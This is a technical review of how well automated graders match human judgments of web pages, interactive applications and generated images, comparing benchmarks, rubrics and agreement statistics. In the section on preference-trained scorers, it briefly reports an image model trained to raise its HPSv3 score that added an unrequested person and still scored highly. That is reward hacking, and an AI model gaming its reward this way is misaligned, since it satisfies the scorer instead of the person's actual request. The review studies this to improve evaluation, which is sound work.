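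The standard version of the test also fails when nearly all verdicts are the same. Suppose three people agree completely on the 240 deliverables above. The grader that rejects everything ties with each person on 220 items and loses on 20, so its win rate is only 0.083 lower than theirs, and it passes when the margin is set at 0.15. The first grader, which finds three quarters of the acceptable work, is 0.146 behind and fails. Calderon and colleagues describe the same flaw in a set of ratings where 89% of the majority verdicts were a 5, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. They correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority verdict is. In the 240-deliverable example, this widens the gap to 0.50 for the grader that rejects everything and to 0.19 for the other. The weighted version is therefore the better choice for testing a grader on work that people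 rarely accept.

Another limitation is that the same people must judge all or most of the items, which rules out public votes and most large evaluation projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human verdicts for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. It then compares agreement in the mixed and all-human panels using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, the mixed panels' alpha is no more than 0.1 × (1 − human alpha) below the all-human panels' alpha. When people agree completely, this margin is zero, so the grader that rejects everything fails.

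In simulations with known correct answers, models that were more accurate than people passed the test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. On a set of real photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with the default prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each.

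The results for generated visual work are harder to use because people barely agreed with each other. Human alpha was 0.12 for preferences between landing pages and between generated images, and 0.04 for generated video. If two options win equally often, an alpha of 0.12 means that two people agree about 56% of the time. Replacing one person with GPT-5.6 Terra raised alpha on landing pages to 0.14, and replacing one with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it on video to 0.08. But in the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so a pass on the video preferences would mean very little. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, and otherwise collecting better human verdicts first.

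## Grading web pages and interactive applications

A team building a grader for web pages has to decide what evidence and instructions to give the grader, and whether it should open and use the page. *WebDevJudge* compares these choices on one set of pages, using graders from 2025. Several later projects report much closer agreement with people, but they test different pages and measure agreement differently.

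### Reading two pages and picking the better one

Li and colleagues tested graders on 654 pairs of web pages that experts had labeled using rubrics. The experts preferred the first page in 269 pairs and the second in 276, and called 109 ties. In pairwise comparison, a model received the request, the source code of both pages and, if it could read images, an opening screenshot of each. It rated both pages on functionality, interface quality, code quality and interactivity, and the totals decided the winner. In single-output grading, the model rated each page without seeing the other, and the researchers then compared the scores.

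| Grader | Agreement, pages graded alone | Agreement, pages side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 67.7% |
| Kimi K2 (code only) | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (code only) | 45.0% | 54.7% |
| Agent that operates the page | 60.6% | – |
| People | – | 84.6% |

The best model scored 14 points below the people. Kimi K2 scored within half a point of GPT-4o, even though only GPT-4o had screenshots. Li and colleagues also removed one kind of evidence at a time from five models that can read images. In pairwise comparison, removing the code lowered scores by 3.7 to 10.7 points, while removing the screenshots lowered them by at most 2.6. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 rated pages one at a time, they agreed with the experts slightly more often without screenshots. However, these screenshots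 showed only the opening view, so other visual evidence could be more useful.

Yes-or-no checks clearly helped only when models graded one page at a time. Models that saw two pages did about as well when they simply picked the better one as when they followed a rating scale or a rubric, and models that reason before answering did best without criteria. This is likely because a second page gives the grader something to compare the first against, while a grader that sees only one page needs the rubric to provide the standard. The difference matters for predicting human acceptance because people usually decide whether to accept a single output.

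Ties make the 14-point gap hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 matched the experts on about 460 pairs. If it missed all 109 ties, it was right on 84% of the pairs where the experts picked a winner. If it got every tie right, that figure drops to 64%. So the gap could come mostly from misjudging whether two pages are equally good, or mostly from picking the wrong page.

Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on these pairs, and 70.3% is a poor estimate of what a grader built today would achieve.

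### Why operating the page did not help

The agent in the table used the rubric as its test plan. The model UI-TARS-1.5 carried out the checks by clicking and typing, and a summarizing step turned the results into a score. The agent agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time, less than the 65.0% that GPT-4.1 reached with the same kind of rubric and no access to the running page. Agreement was 55.7% when the agent used only the rubric's checks of behavior, 51.1% with only the checks of visible elements, and 39.5% with only the checks of the page's purpose. The last figure may be low because both pages usually pass those checks, which results in a tie.

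Li and colleagues attribute the weak result to errors that build up from one stage to the next. Requests are often vague, so a plan may be too general to distinguish between two pages, or so specific that a page fails over a small variation. Even with a sound plan, the agent may click the wrong thing or misread what happened.

On the 502 checks with known answers, the agent passed fewer broken features than the code reader but rejected more working ones. The published precision (the share of passed features that work), recall (also called sensitivity) and accuracy imply that about 279 of the features worked and 223 did not. Each grader's specificity follows from these counts and the published figures.

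| | GPT-4.1, reading code | UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 72% | 82% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | about 57% | about 81% |

GPT-4.1 passed about 97 of the 223 broken features and UI-TARS-1.5 about 42, but UI-TARS-1.5 also rejected 83 of the 279 working ones.

Combining the two graders helped only slightly, even though they make different mistakes. Li and colleagues counted a behavior check as passed if either the agent or the code reader passed it. Agreement on whole pages rose from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1, and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3.

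That rule cannot remove any of the code reader's false acceptances, because it still accepts everything the code reader passes. Requiring both graders to pass a feature would remove many of them. If their errors were independent, requiring both would give a sensitivity of about 63% and a specificity of about 92% on the 502 checks, while accepting a pass from either would give a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 46%. Accuracy would stay near 75% either way. Requiring both therefore suits a team that sends work straight to clients, while accepting either suits a team that only wants to avoid discarding good drafts.

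Better evidence does not help a grader that reads its instructions too literally, as both the code reader and the agent did with the row of stars labeled "Presentation". Checks may work better if they describe the function, such as "the user can give this category its own star rating", and omit labels the requester did not specify.

### Why ArtifactsBench reports 91%

*ArtifactsBench* (2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, has 1,825 tasks, including building small games, simulations and management systems. Its software runs each output in a browser and takes three timed screenshots, meant to show the output before, during and after an interaction. A vision-language model receives the screenshots, the request, the coding model's full answer and a ten-item checklist for that task, and scores each item out of 10. A language model drafted the checklists and people revised them.

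The team reports 94.4% ranking consistency with WebDev Arena, the public voting site where *WebDevJudge* got its pages, and up to 90.95% pairwise agreement with engineers. Both figures seem hard to reconcile with the 70.3% figure.

The 94.4% measures how closely two rankings of models agree, not the share of pages judged correctly. It is based on the total number of places that models move from one ranking to the other. With 12 models, for example, the largest possible total is 72. Swapping two pairs of neighbors moves models four places in total, which gives 1 − 4/72 = 94.4%. A random order would average about 34%.

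The 90.95% does concern individual outputs. Engineers scored the work of six models on 280 requests without seeing the grader's scores, and the median of their scores became the reference. The six outputs for each request form 15 pairs, and 90.95% is the share of pairs that the grader and the engineers put in the same order. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *WebDevJudge*, the same model reached only 65.8% when it compared pages side by side and 50.3% when it scored them separately, as it does in *ArtifactsBench*. A stronger grading model therefore cannot explain the difference.

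Ties explain some of the gap. A measure based on the order of two total scores has few ties, whereas a sixth of the *WebDevJudge* pairs are ties. Even if Gemini had missed every tie, its agreement on the remaining pairs would be 79% when it compared them side by side and 60% when it scored them separately, still leaving a gap of 12 or 31 points, respectively.

The choice of pairs may matter more. When every pair among six models counts, as in *ArtifactsBench*, many pairs compare a strong model with a weak one; average scores there run from 26 to 57 out of 100. Li and colleagues, by contrast, removed blank and broken pages before the experts saw them, which also removed some of the easiest comparisons. *WebCraftBench* (2026) suggests how much difficulty matters. Its grader agreed with carefully reviewed human votes on 168 of 197 pairs of applications (85.3%), and on more than 90% of the pairs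 where its own two scores differed by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. A developer can treat a small score gap as a warning sign, since measuring it doesn't require a human verdict.

The evidence given to graders also differs. Going from one screenshot to three raised Gemini's agreement with the engineers from 87.1% to 90.95%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a weaker model, agreed 72.4% of the time with no screenshots, 68.1% with one and 71.3% with three, so screenshots seem to help only graders that read them well. In another comparison within *ArtifactsBench*, Gemini reached 79.1% agreement from code alone and 74.9% from screenshots alone, so code was again the better single source. These last two figures aren't comparable with the 90.95% because the samples seem to differ. Qwen's agreement from code alone is ten points lower in the second comparison than in the first.

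Ties, easier pairs and better evidence could together account for the whole gap, but the published figures do not show how much each contributes. Running the *ArtifactsBench* grader on the 654 *WebDevJudge* pairs would settle this with fairly little work.

### Rubrics written for a single page

In *WebVR*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026) had models recreate a web page from a screen recording. The grader sees a recording of the new page and its code, and answers 32 to 248 yes-or-no checks written for that page. Each check covers one visible property, such as whether an element is aligned correctly or whether an animation starts on hover. For 50 pages, five interface experts chose the recreation that was closer to the original, and Dai and colleagues compared the experts' consensus with the order of the grader's scores. The table gives the average for three graders.

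| Evidence | Agreement without rubric | Agreement with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

The 96% in Dai and colleagues' summary is the result for one grader, Kimi-K2.5, given the rubric and both kinds of evidence. The other two graders reached 86% and 78% under the same conditions. The 96% is based on 48 of 50 pages, which gives a 95% interval of about 87% to 99%. It is also the highest of nine results with a rubric, so a new sample would probably give a lower figure.

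Even so, the rubric raised average agreement by 23 points when graders had code and video, compared with about four points for GPT-4.1 in *WebDevJudge*. The task probably explains much of the difference. A recording specifies what the page should look like, so a long list of small checks can cover nearly everything the experts were comparing. A request such as "build a book review page" leaves most of the page's appearance unspecified, so a rubric writer has to guess what the requester cares about.

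The way the rubrics were made also favors the grader. Language models wrote the checks from a description of the page, an automated grader applied them to the reference recording, and Dai and colleagues deleted every check that the reference failed. This is reasonable for things the recording does not show, since no one could recreate them. But it also deletes checks for properties that were present and that the grader missed, so the remaining rubric is fitted to what such a grader can detect. Experts can see the missed properties and may judge a recreation by them, but the rubric no longer checks them.

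Another reason for caution about Kimi-K2.5 is that it wrote descriptions used to build the benchmark and ranked first among the 19 models whose pages it graded. It led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.65 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.48 between repeated gradings.

Graders did slightly better with video than with code, the reverse of the result for opening screenshots. Motion and hover effects are part of the task, and a recording shows them directly. Dai and colleagues note that a model that reads only code may give a high score to a page that renders as a blank screen. But the order of the two is uncertain, because one of the three graders did better with code and each page in the sample counts for two points. Having both helped more clearly, at least with a rubric. Without a rubric, two of the three graders agreed with the experts less often with code and video than with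 video alone.

### Operating the page with a map of expected results

*WebRISE* (2026) gives its agent much more structure than the one in *WebDevJudge* had. For each of 442 tasks, it lists the states that a page should be able to reach and the user actions that lead from one state to another. The software tests each action as follows:

1. It restores the starting state by replaying actions that have already worked.
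2. It takes a screenshot, and an agent tries to achieve a goal stated in plain words, choosing its own clicks.
3. It takes a second screenshot, and GPT-5-mini compares both pictures and a log of changes in the page with the expected results.
4. It passes the action only if the agent completed it and every expected result occurred.

One test involves unchecking the only selected item in a shopping cart. On a faulty page, the checkbox changes, but the total price stays the same and the checkout button remains active. A grader that checked only for a response to the click would pass this page. Looking good doesn't show that a page works either. Pages that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B built from structured text descriptions scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality, but only 15.5% of the required actions worked.

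The software also records whether an action gave a wrong result, could not be completed, or required a starting state that could not be reached. This helps a developer find cases where the agent may be at fault. But the scores don't make this distinction, so anything other than a pass counts against the page.

In *WebRISE*, the grader matched the majority of human annotators on 84% of 300 interactions, with a kappa of 0.74, while two people matched each other on 88%, with a kappa of 0.81. On the visual quality of 300 pages, the grader's figures were 81% and 0.69, and the people's were 85% and 0.77. The comparison somewhat favors the grader, because only the grader was measured against a majority. The paper describes these figures as agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts, but with only two possible verdicts, 84% agreement allows a kappa of at most 0.69, not 0.74. Either the annotators used more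 than two grades or some of the numbers are wrong.

A test with planted defects is easier to interpret. The researchers planted 25 defects in how working pages keep track of their state, and the grader, which uses a map of those states, detected 16. A grader that checks isolated results detected 8 when any verdict short of a clear pass counted as detection, and 1 when only a clear failure counted. The map of states therefore helps. On another 100 damaged pages, the same grading model detected 95 defects, which suggests that the detection rate depends heavily on which defects are planted.

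Small rules inside a grader can matter as much as its overall design. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests applications built from design mockups. People marked 8,487 controls in the designs, and software finds each one in the running application and tries it. The software originally counted a click that should lead to another page as a success if the web address changed. Three raters judged 24 controls from screenshots taken before and after each test, and the software agreed with them on only half, which is worse than chance (kappa −0.20). Many applications show new content without changing the address, and some change the address but display a fallback page. Guo and colleagues switched to checking whether the expected content appeared, and agreement rose to 88% (kappa 0.68).

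They found the flaw and measured the improvement on the same 24 controls, so new controls would probably show a smaller gain. The 95% interval for the 88% is also wide, from about 69% to 96%. Still, three people using 24 controls caught a rule that would have corrupted thousands of verdicts.

*VISTA* also scores whether controls are in the right place. Across 40 applications, this score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of how closely the pages matched the design. CLIP, a model that measures how similar two images are overall, had a correlation of 0.04. One reason is that CLIP responds to photographs, which coding agents usually replace with placeholders. The CLIP result comes from only 20 applications, though, and its interval runs from −0.49 to 0.58, so it is too imprecise to show whether CLIP is useful for this purpose.

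### What the newer agreement figures cover

Graders in five other 2026 projects also agreed fairly well with people: *TeleGen*, *EvoWeb* by Nukrai and colleagues, *LongWebBench*, *JoyFrontBench* and *Omni2Web*.

| Project | What people judged | Number of items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TeleGen* | Whether a task in the application succeeded | 60 | 90.0% |
| *EvoWeb* | Whether a test passed, partly passed or failed | 300 | 92.0%, with half credit for near misses |
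| *LongWebBench* | Whether a step in a task succeeded | 455 | 89.5% |
| *JoyFrontBench* | Whether a criterion was met | 726 | 83.5% |
| *Omni2Web* | Yes-or-no items, by component | 122 to 798 | 69% to 82% |

The three highest figures come from people who reviewed records of the agent's own session. In *EvoWeb*, annotators saw the agent's screenshots and actions, and opened the application only for the 13% of tests where the screenshots were not enough. Reviewing the record is a good way to test whether the grader draws the right conclusion from what happened, but a weaker way to test whether the agent tried the right things. If an agent never finds the button that saves a review, a person reading the record may also conclude that the page has no such button. To catch these errors, a team should have some people use the application without seeing the agent's session.

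*TeleGen* reports enough detail to estimate false passes and false failures separately. An agent called WebVoyager had passed 493 tasks and failed 154. One person, who could not see these verdicts, reviewed 30 of each and agreed with 28 of the passes and 26 of the failures. Scaled up to all 647 tasks, this gives a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 80%, meaning that WebVoyager passed about one in five of the tasks the reviewer would have failed. These estimates are rough because only 30 passes and 30 failures were reviewed. UI-TARS-1.5 had a similar specificity on the *WebDevJudge* checks but a sensitivity of only 70%. Newer agents may be better at operating working pages, although the different tasks and review method could also explain the difference.

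An average can hide errors of this kind. On the *Omni2Web* component that scores revisions to a website, the grader's average score was identical to people's, yet the two disagreed on 31% of the 122 items. On another component, which measures whether requested edits were carried out, the grader scored almost 11 points lower than people did. Nukrai and colleagues' grader erred less, and in the other direction. It scored five points higher than people on tests of how parts of an application work together, though it matched their average almost exactly on functional tests (0.770 against 0.775).

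A grader that agrees well with people on individual requirements can still make poor decisions about whole applications. A task in *WebRISE* has about 12 requirements on average. Suppose a grader accepts an application only if it passes all 12, recognizes each working feature 96% of the time, and makes its errors independently. It would then accept only about 61% of flawless applications (0.96¹²). It would also reject some applications that a client would accept despite a small fault. *JoyFrontBench* treats agreement about whole applications as a separate target, but the only whole-task verdicts it reports are 15 pairwise comparisons, of which the grader got 13 right. None of the five checks had people say whether they would accept the application as finished work.

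### Choosing evidence for each check

A developer can give the grader different evidence for different checks. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides the quality of a web application into 24 measures and assigns code or screenshots to each. Ordinary software checks the measures that have a fixed rule, such as whether errors appear when the page runs. Only four measures use a screenshot, and all four concern general appearance and layout. To judge whether the page looks the way the user asked, a model reads the code without rendering it. For example, one user request is for a timer in a particular tomato red. The model can confirm from the code that the color is there, but if another element covers the timer, only a rendered page will show the problem.

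Screenshots are a reasonable basis for judging layout when there is a design to compare with. In *LongWebBench*, a grader scored how well 100 pages reproduced the structure of a reference screenshot, and its scores correlated at 0.83 with the average of three people's ratings. Judging motion requires video. *Cookie-Bench* measured how much each kind of evidence helps a grader compare web pages on 132 requests. The full grader matched people's preferences 61.6% of the time, and agreement fell by 4.9 points without video and 7.8 points without any vision. Removing the step that postpones scoring lowered agreement by 21 points, so a grader that commits to scores too early may make poor use of good evidence.

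A grader has to use the page to check behavior that depends on the user's earlier actions. In *WebCoder* (2026), an agent checked a list that should hold at most six items. It filled the list, confirmed that a seventh click had no effect, and marked the page down because no message explained why. It did the same in three separate sessions. Repeating a session reveals unstable verdicts, but an agent that misunderstands a requirement can make the same mistake each time. The agent also measured distances on the page in pixels, which people rarely do by eye.

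Grading by live use is slow, and some outputs can be graded without it. Rahman, Kartha and Prince (2026), in *Beyond Static Charts*, graded interactive charts with a browser check that the chart loads and a model's judgment of its controls, data and appearance. In a sample of 1,000 charts, 502 passed. People then tried the controls of all 502, and 493 charts responded correctly. These charts may be a favorable case. Their code states directly which control changes which part of the chart, so less can go wrong than in a shop or a booking system, and the system that made them had also tested and repaired them before grading. The audit covered only charts that passed, so it measures the rate of false acceptances among them, about 2%, but not how many working charts the grader rejected.

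## Grading images and video

An image grader has only the request and the picture, with no buttons to click or source code to read. If the request is "five red cups left of a lamp", prompt match means the picture shows exactly that. Visual quality means the cups and lamp look right, without melted handles or impossible shadows. Taste is whether people like the picture. A picture of four beautiful cups can do well on quality and taste but still fail the request, so any grader that returns a single number has to weigh these three criteria against each other.

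### Object detectors with rules

*GenEval*, a 2023 benchmark, combines an object detector with CLIP, which can measure how well an image fits a phrase. A grader of this kind would handle the cups roughly as follows:

1. The detector draws a box around everything it recognizes as a cup or a lamp.
2. A rule checks that there are exactly five cup boxes and at least one lamp box.
3. CLIP compares each cropped cup with a list of color names, and the closest name has to be "red".
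4. A rule checks that the center of every cup box is to the left of the lamp box's center.

A developer can easily trace a failure to a particular box or rule, but the scores depend on the detector's accuracy. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) shows that detectors often misjudge artistic styles that are rare in their training data, and that badly distorted pictures can still get high scores. For example, a cup that has fused with a lamp may still count as a cup. On pictures from GenEval's own collection, GenEval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings of prompt match, compared with 0.60 for its successor, GenEval 2. GenEval has also become less accurate on newer image models.

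### Questions about the picture

*TIFA*, also from 2023, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with expected answers, and a second model to answer them from the picture. For the cups, the questions could be whether there are cups, how many there are, what color they are, whether there is a lamp, and whether the cups are to its left. A picture of four red cups to the left of a lamp would match four of the five expected answers and score 80%, although whoever asked for five cups would probably reject it.

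The score also depends on how the questions divide up the request. Marjit and colleagues found that models tend to write overlapping questions, which inflates the score. With three more questions about whether the cups are red, the same faulty picture would score seven out of eight, or 88%.

*VQAScore* grades an image by the probability a vision-language model assigns to it matching the prompt, without using a list of questions. This takes less computation, but a single probability doesn't show which requirement failed.

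*DynEval* scores quality as well as prompt match. It lists the objects in the picture and their relations, then writes questions about each object's shape, texture and completeness. A picture with 6 to 10 objects gets about 32 of these questions. Each answer is a score from 1 to 5, and the final score is the average of the match score and the quality score. If the prompt asks for five cups, a picture of four flawless cups might get 3 for match and 5 for quality, while a picture of five misshapen cups might get 5 and 3, so both would average 4. A team that wants to predict human acceptance should keep the two scores separate and set a minimum for each.

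Marjit and colleagues trained their grader on 250,000 examples graded by a larger model, without any human ratings. Across seven datasets, its scores had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.80 with people's ratings of how well outputs matched their prompts. That comparison does not separately test the grader's quality score.

### Scorers trained on human preferences

PickScore and the HPS series learn from people's choices between two pictures. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), PickScore's training data contains about 500,000 choices by members of the public, and HPSv3's contains about a million. The scorer gives each picture a number r, and training adjusts these numbers to fit the votes through this formula:

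P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose a picture of four prettily lit cups scores 1.2 and a picture of five plain cups scores 0.7. The formula then predicts that 62% of people will prefer the picture of four cups. It uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every picture made for a prompt would fit the votes equally well. The votes therefore can't be used to set a passing score, and a developer has to set one using pictures that people have accepted or rejected.

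VQAScore, which is based on a direct question about prompt match, correlated more strongly with people's ratings of prompt match than PickScore or HPSv2 did on all seven of Marjit and colleagues' datasets. On one of them, the correlations were 0.70 for VQAScore, 0.43 for PickScore and 0.36 for HPSv2.

An image model trained to please such a scorer can exploit the difference. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained to raise its HPSv3 score. When the prompt asked for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, the model added an unrequested person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

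### General models that compare two images

A general vision-language model can also compare two pictures without special training. One grading prompt, reproduced in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), includes instructions to reason step by step about each criterion, give scores from 1 to 6, and ignore the order of the two pictures. But *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes the bias toward one position as hard to remove through prompting alone, so it is safer to judge every pair in both orders.

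*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a rubric for each request before comparing two pictures. The rubric gives each criterion a weight. Each picture gets a score from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and the picture with the higher weighted total wins.

Suppose the image of four pretty cups scores 1 for count, 4 for color and position, and 4 for quality, while the image of five plain cups scores 4, 4 and 2. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the plain cups win by 3.6 to 2.8. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the pretty cups win by 3.7 to 2.6. Only the weights differ between the two results, so they determine whether prompt match or appearance counts for more. A developer can at least read the weights and object to them, which is impossible with PickScore's single number.

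### Agreement on single requirements

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides detailed evidence on how well graders check whether an image matches its prompt. It has 600 prompts in English and Chinese, each with a short and a long version and up to ten requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the image, the prompt and the list of requirements, and marks each requirement as pass or fail with an explanation.

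Wang and colleagues checked these verdicts on 1,200 items, each consisting of a prompt, a picture and one requirement. They spread the items evenly over ten image models, ten kinds of requirement, both languages and both prompt lengths. Five annotators judged every item without seeing the grader's verdict or the image model's name, and the majority verdict served as the reference. For the human baseline, they compared each annotator's verdicts with the majority of the other four.

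People judged 992 of the 1,200 requirements satisfied and 208 unsatisfied. These totals and the published error counts give each grader's sensitivity and specificity.

| Grader | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 94.8% | 0.78 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 | 91% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.53 | 90% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 | 84% | 38% |
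| Passing everything | 82.7% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The human baseline is slightly inflated because it leaves out the 3% of judgments where the other four annotators split evenly, but the gap is still large. Gemini's 86% is only about three points above what a grader would score by passing everything.

Gemini wrongly passed 35% of the unsatisfied requirements and wrongly failed fewer than 10% of the satisfied ones, so it is too lenient for a team that relies on the grader to catch bad pictures. Wang and colleagues call it moderately conservative because it wrongly failed 95 requirements and wrongly passed 73, but there were nearly five times as many satisfied requirements as unsatisfied ones.

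Wang and colleagues also trained a model that a team can run on its own computers to reproduce Gemini's verdicts. It agreed with people on 83% of the items, with a kappa of 0.57. Those figures imply that it passed no more than about 15 of the 208 unsatisfied requirements but failed about a fifth of the satisfied ones. This is surprising for a model trained to copy Gemini, and is worth checking on new pictures before using the model as a strict filter.

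Gemini's 168 disagreements with the majority of annotators had these main causes:

| Main cause | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions or logical combinations | 20 | 28 | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous position, relation or action | 19 | 22 | 24.4% |
| Borderline visual evidence | 16 | 20 | 21.4% |
| Reading or judging text in the picture | 8 | 14 | 13.1% |
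| Subjective or vague requirement | 10 | 11 | 12.5% |

The top two causes account for 53% of the errors, and the cups request could easily trigger both. The request combines a number, a color and a position, and "left" could mean the viewer's left or the left side of a lamp that faces the viewer. A sixth cup half hidden behind the lamp would be borderline evidence. Splitting the request into separate checks and defining "left" as the viewer's left might prevent some of these errors, but not those caused by a half-hidden cup.

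Gemini did best on style, where it agreed with the human majority on 90% of items, and worst on logical reasoning, at 80%. People also agreed with each other most on style (94%) and least on logical reasoning (86%). Across the ten kinds of requirement, Gemini's agreement with people correlated at 0.97 with people's agreement with each other. Some of Gemini's errors therefore probably come from requirements that are hard for anyone to judge.

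None of this did much harm to the ranking of the ten image models. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with people's, and both put the same three models on top in the same order. Even Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which passed 62% of the unsatisfied requirements, reached 0.90. Human rankings need a fairly large sample. Rankings from 100 to 200 items had an average correlation of only 0.59 to 0.73 with the ranking from all 1,200. With 600 to 800 items, the correlation was at least 0.90, but that takes 3,000 to 4,000 judgments with five annotators per item.

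### Agreement on which image is better

An overall preference combines prompt match, quality and taste. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of generated images and 1,000 pairs of edited images. Three professional annotators judged each pair without knowing which models had made the images. The table adds later results on the same pairs from *RubricRM* and from *VIEScore2* (2026), which has graders score each image on its own. Random guessing would score 50%.

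| Grader | Format | Generated images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Side by side | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Side by side | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| RubricRM (9B) | Side by side | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5 | Side by side | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Side by side | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | One at a time | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | Side by side | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| HPSv3 | One at a time | 60.2% | – |
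| Qwen3-VL-8B | Side by side | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| PickScore | One at a time | 58.6% | – |
| VQAScore | One at a time | 58.3% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | One at a time | 56.6% | 57.9% |
| HPSv2 | One at a time | 54.7% | – |

The 20-point gap between people and the best graders would be smaller on ordinary pairs. Hu and colleagues removed pairs that nearly all of nine models judged the same way, which made the test harder for graders. They also removed ties and pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly, which made it easier for people. Without such filtering, people may hardly agree, as with the image preferences in *AltRA-Test*.

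Graders seem to do better when they compare pictures side by side. Qwen3-VL-8B did about three points worse on generated images and four points worse on edited ones when it graded each picture alone, although the instructions probably differed too. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, graded pictures one at a time and did much worse than Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, did side by side. GPT-5.6 Terra's results are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model could compare pairs.

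RubricRM nearly matches Gemini 3 Pro on generated images and slightly exceeds it on edited ones, despite having only nine billion parameters. Part of its training data came from EvalMuse, which also supplied 39% of the benchmark's prompts for generated images. Some of RubricRM's success on generated images may therefore come from familiarity with that kind of prompt.

Trained scorers look better on data that resembles their training data. Kao and colleagues found that prompted general models can be up to 10% less accurate than trained scorers on the PickScore and HPS collections. The order reverses in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, where Qwen3-VL-32B beats all the older scorers on generated images. Hu and colleagues suggest that several scorers were trained on images from older models and transfer poorly to images from newer ones.

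A grader may also be less accurate when it is used to choose the best of several drafts from one model. On the benchmark's generated images, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different image models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model, which tend to differ in smaller ways. Asking the grader repeatedly does little to help. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 71.3% to 72.5%, so most of its errors are evidently not random.

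Accuracy also varies with the kind of edit. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports in its supplement that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 84.6% on edits that add a lot of text, but 68.5% on edits that combine several pictures. Annotators also rated instruction following, image quality and text rendering separately. The accuracy figures cover only the overall preference, so they don't show which of these qualities a grader misjudged.

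The filtering may also have removed pairs on which the models agreed with each other but people would have disagreed with them all. Hu and colleagues discarded a pair as too easy, before any person saw it, if at least 17 of 18 verdicts from the nine models agreed.

### When graders agree with each other

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), a study of the cultural values that generated pictures convey, found this kind of shared disagreement with people. Its prompts leave the values open. Given "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom", one picture may show the teacher as an authority, and another may show the teacher listening to a student as an equal.

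Three people and three vision-language models judged 60 pairs of pictures, deciding which picture expressed a given value more strongly or whether the two were about the same. Two image systems made the pictures in each pair from the same prompt. The models judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same.

| Comparison | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
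| Two graders | 74% | 0.55 |
| Two people | 54% | 0.30 |
| Best grader (Gemini) and majority of people | 50% | 0.30 |
| Majority of graders and majority of people | 38% | 0.15 |

Most of the disagreement was about ties. The majority of people rated the two pictures about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, while the majority of graders did so in only 5. In the 30 pairs where most people preferred one picture, the graders' majority picked the same one 22 times. The 38% agreement rate corresponds to 23 matching verdicts, so the graders' majority matched the human verdict on only one of the 30 ties.

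The kappa of 0.55 between graders is not evidence that they agree with people, because graders can agree by sharing a standard that people do not. Taking a majority vote of the graders did worse than using Gemini alone.

The sample is small, and agreement among people had a kappa of just 0.30, so their majority is a noisy reference. The graders may also have detected real differences that people considered too slight to matter. A grader meant to predict people's verdicts would still have to learn when to disregard such differences. It could score both pictures and call a tie when the scores are close, with the cutoff chosen on pairs that people have judged. Those pairs need to include ties, which *Multimodal RewardBench 2* leaves out.

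Lyu and colleagues' graders did better when they only had to decide whether a picture expressed a value at all. The majority of graders agreed with the majority of people on 84.2% of 720 such decisions about 60 pictures (kappa 0.65). People found a value expressed in 286 cases, and the graders found 187 of those, a sensitivity of 65%. The graders reported a value in only 15 of the 434 cases where people found none. People and graders worked from the same list of possible evidence proposed by models, so the test may miss evidence that the models overlooked. People could add to the list, but they added only 17 items.

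### Video

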